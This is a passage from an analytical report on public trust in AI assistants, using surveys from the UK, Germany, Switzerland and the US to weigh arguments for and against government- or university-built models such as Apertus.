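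Zou, who works at the marketing technology firm Profound, concludes that trust comes from use rather than reputation. That fits Claude better than the market leaders. 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it put it in their top three, and the share for Gemini was 60%, so reputation evidently matters a good deal for well-known models. A single survey also can't show that using Claude raises trust in it, since people who already trust Claude are more likely to start using it, as Zou acknowledges.

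The survey did not include a government provider. If trust in a government assistant followed the same pattern as trust in a little-known private one, polls taken before its launch would underestimate how much its eventual users would trust it. But a government already has a reputation, and people who think badly of it may never try its assistant.

*AI chatbots in public services* (2023) reports a British trial of chatbots on government web pages, run by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a government unit. In November 2023, BIT asked about 5,000 UK adults to use official websites to solve two problems, a dispute over a rent increase and a child's constipation. About a fifth, chosen at random, saw only the normal page. The rest also saw one of four chatbots, all running on OpenAI's model.

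| Share of participants (%) | No chatbot | Four chatbot versions |
|---|---|---|
| Government should use AI to give information on problems like these | 63 | 72 to 77 |
| AI is trustworthy | 46 | 53 to 59 |
| The information in the task was trustworthy | 92 | 89 to 92 |

Seeing a chatbot raised support for government AI and trust in AI in general, even though only 40% of those who saw one sent it a message. The size of the effect on trust is uncertain because BIT's written account gives different figures, 56% without a chatbot and 63% with one.

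Participants who had access to a chatbot scored slightly lower on the questions than those who read only the page, although BIT found no errors in the chatbots' answers. BIT suggests that the chatbot distracted people from a short, clear page. Trust rose even though scores fell, so a popular government chatbot may not be useful.

BIT did not test the same chatbot on a company's website, so the trial cannot show whether the government setting added anything. A version that first explained how the bot worked and the limits of AI advice raised trust as much as the plain version of the same size. The public has also changed since 2023. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that between 63% and 70% of respondents at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of these models' answers on subjects such as public services, health and the law. People who use chatbots every week would probably react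 less to finding one on a government page.

### European polls on home-grown AI

*Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, reports a telephone survey of 1,003 people in Germany. It found that 67% would like to use a German AI, 65% thought the EU should develop an AI, and 72% thought Germany was too dependent on the United States for AI.

Among Germans who use AI, 71% use ChatGPT and 4% use Le Chat, an assistant that the French company Mistral has offered for years. Most German AI users (77%) had never heard of Le Chat. These figures do not prove that the wish for German AI is insincere, because Le Chat is not German and people can't choose a product they do not know.

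Bitkom's questions also don't specify who should build the German model, so respondents could have been thinking of a start-up in Heidelberg, a university or a federal ministry. The 65% who want the EU to develop an AI come closer to endorsing a state-built model, but they would not necessarily trust it with their medical questions.

Other polls also show more support for European technology in principle than when people choose a provider. In a YouGov poll, almost two-thirds of Europeans liked the idea of replacing American technology services with European ones, though they disagreed about whether it was realistic (Scott, 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*). In YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026), five national samples picked the factors that mattered most to them when choosing a technology provider, such as an email or cloud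 storage service. Between 4% and 14% picked a headquarters in the EU or an allied country, while price and quality each got 40% or more in every sample.

YouGov's question may understate how much origin matters, because respondents could pick only two factors and between 27% and 54% picked data security. Some of those who picked data security may doubt foreign firms in particular. A poll in six EU countries, reported in TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026), found that 84% did not trust American companies with personal data and 93% did not trust Chinese ones. A European model could benefit from that distrust, but so could a private European company.

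Pollsters do not seem to have published comparable questions about the South Korean service. Its early user numbers will be a poor measure of trust. Only about 2 million of South Korea's roughly 23 million generative AI users pay for it, according to Edaily. Many of the others may use a free, unlimited service whatever they think of the ministry.

### Does trust in universities carry over to their models?

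People in most countries trust universities with AI more than they trust governments or big technology companies, so a university-built model such as Apertus might start with an advantage. This is an inference, because no published survey appears to measure trust in Apertus.

The closest evidence comes from EPFL, which helped build one such model. Its AI Center's *Bürger:innenversammlung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) reports a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland on whom they trusted to develop and use AI responsibly. The share with high trust was 57% for universities and research institutes, 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 10% of those invited replied, and people who distrust EPFL may have been less likely to do so, which would inflate the figure for universities. But the 32-point gap between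 the Swiss authorities and technology companies is far larger than such a bias could easily explain.

In the same survey, 70% of respondents had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year, so at least 60% had used one without having high trust in the companies that make them. If distrust of a model's builder keeps so few people from using it, trust in the builder may not attract many users.

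In the visa experiment by Horvath and colleagues, an algorithm with a university's name attached had a small advantage over one with a private company's name, but none over one with the Home Office's. The algorithm sorted visa applications, so people might judge a chatbot differently.

People may also trust the model less than they trust the university. They know universities for teaching and research, and few are likely to have seen one run a service that millions use at once. Users may never learn who trained the model. An applicant at Ticino's migration office, for example, sees only a translated letter from the canton. Officials who choose a model know where it came from and can value its openness in ways the applicant cannot.

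Using the model could also weaken the university's advantage in trust. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that some early users called the model "unusable". In Mayer's terms, people may believe a university has integrity but find that its chatbot lacks ability.

### The case for a public option

Some American writers want the government to provide an AI assistant that competes with companies' products. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares such an assistant to public roads and the postal service. He argues that it would guarantee universal access, set a standard of price, quality and ethics that companies must match, and give the public a say in how developers design models.

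In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that a government that owns AI companies will want their value to rise and so will go easy on them, and they cite Norway's wealth fund and its oil shares as a precedent. They prefer a public option, a publicly run model like Apertus, which would avoid that conflict. They also warn that "sovereign AI" can mean public investment in private products without public control. The journalist Ezra Klein called for a publicly controlled model as capable as the best private ones, along with cheaper computing for universities and public agencies, according to an AI-written summary of his column in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026).

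The argument for government-built models starts from distrust of companies, which American voters share. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported a June 2026 poll in which voters saw big technology companies as a greater threat to the country than big government, though very conservative voters thought the opposite and Republicans were split. But in Morning Consult's poll a month earlier, Americans distrusted the federal government with AI even more than they distrusted AI companies. People can fear a company's power and still expect the government to do a worse job. In Switzerland, where people trust the authorities far more than they trust technology companies, the same proposal would start from a much stronger position.

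The claim about public control has more to do with legitimacy than trust. The government answers to voters, so people have more reason to accept the rules it sets for an AI assistant than rules set by a company, even if they doubt that the assistant is any good. But an election every few years is a weak check on one chatbot.

A public assistant could put competitive pressure on companies even if most people did not trust it. A company might improve its terms if even a tenth of its users threatened to leave. For that threat to be credible, the public assistant would have to be well known and good enough to switch to, and Le Chat shows that a European alternative can fail to become well known.

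### The case against

**Cost.** *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by the economist Jeremy Nighohossian, argues that the government would have to compete for scarce chips and engineers with some of the richest companies in history, and would place its data centres where politicians wanted them. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes government ownership more generally. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) says that hiring and keeping leading experts takes more than a bigger budget. The 2024 Brookings essay that cites Taiwan suggests an agency on the scale of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with 3,400 staff and $1.65 billion a year.

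Trust surveys cannot settle whether that money would be well spent. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices in Zou's choice experiment, so a free, unlimited assistant would probably find users. Their use of it would show that people like free services, but the government might mistake it for trust.

Nighohossian predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. Apertus partly supports his prediction. A specialist at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses the model, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap, but a Zurich agency still found its answers less faithful to their sources than those of commercial models. One of the project's leaders told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is not meant to compete with companies' most advanced models. Salathé (2026), in *Künstliche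 Intelligenz*, calls it the best fully open academic model but says that it does not compare with commercial ones, for lack of resources and for legal reasons.

In the visa experiment, a moderate gain in accuracy outweighed the disadvantage of a private developer. If chatbots are similar, a public model that is noticeably worse will lose most people who would otherwise prefer it. This is less of a problem for narrow tasks. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages or with sensitive documents, and people at a migration office may care more about confidentiality than about a model's skill at mathematics.

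**Surveillance.** People tell assistants about their health, money and marriages, and a government that runs one could read what they write. Zou's respondents valued a guarantee against human review of their conversations at $11.20 a month, compared with $6.46 for ad-free answers and $2.97 for a promise not to train models on their data. A public assistant could easily offer the last two, but together they are worth $9.43, less than the guarantee against human review. By these figures, a user who was sure that officials would read her conversations would prefer a private assistant that guaranteed no human review, even if it showed ads and trained on her data, if the two were otherwise equal. Zou did not ask about officials, and people may worry more about the state reading their conversations than about a company's contractor doing so.

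Many people would probably not trust the state with their personal information, since protecting it was what the OECD's respondents least expected of agencies that use AI. This concern applies to an assistant that the government runs on its own computers, but much less to a state-built model that people or organisations can download and run themselves, such as Apertus.

**Political control of answers.** Someone has to decide which sources a model uses, and Nighohossian expects the party in power to interfere. Many Americans would probably suspect the same. Which party's supporters are more suspicious could change with the presidency, as it did with doubts about AI regulation in Pew Research Center surveys. A federal AI assistant might therefore lose one half of its audience and gain the other whenever the presidency changes parties.

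Schneier proposes that a transparent and accountable agency build the models. Universities are somewhat more independent of ministers, although governments fund them. Open training data let outsiders look for political bias, but most users will never inspect the data and must rely on experts or journalists to do it.

Distrust would not necessarily protect people from a biased model. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) had participants talk to a model described as either American or Chinese. The label slightly changed how much they trusted the model as they would a person, but not how much they trusted it to work properly. The conversations shifted their attitudes, and the label did not affect the size of the shift. The study compared countries rather than a government and a company, but if the result carries over, people who suspect a government's model of bias could still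 be persuaded by it.
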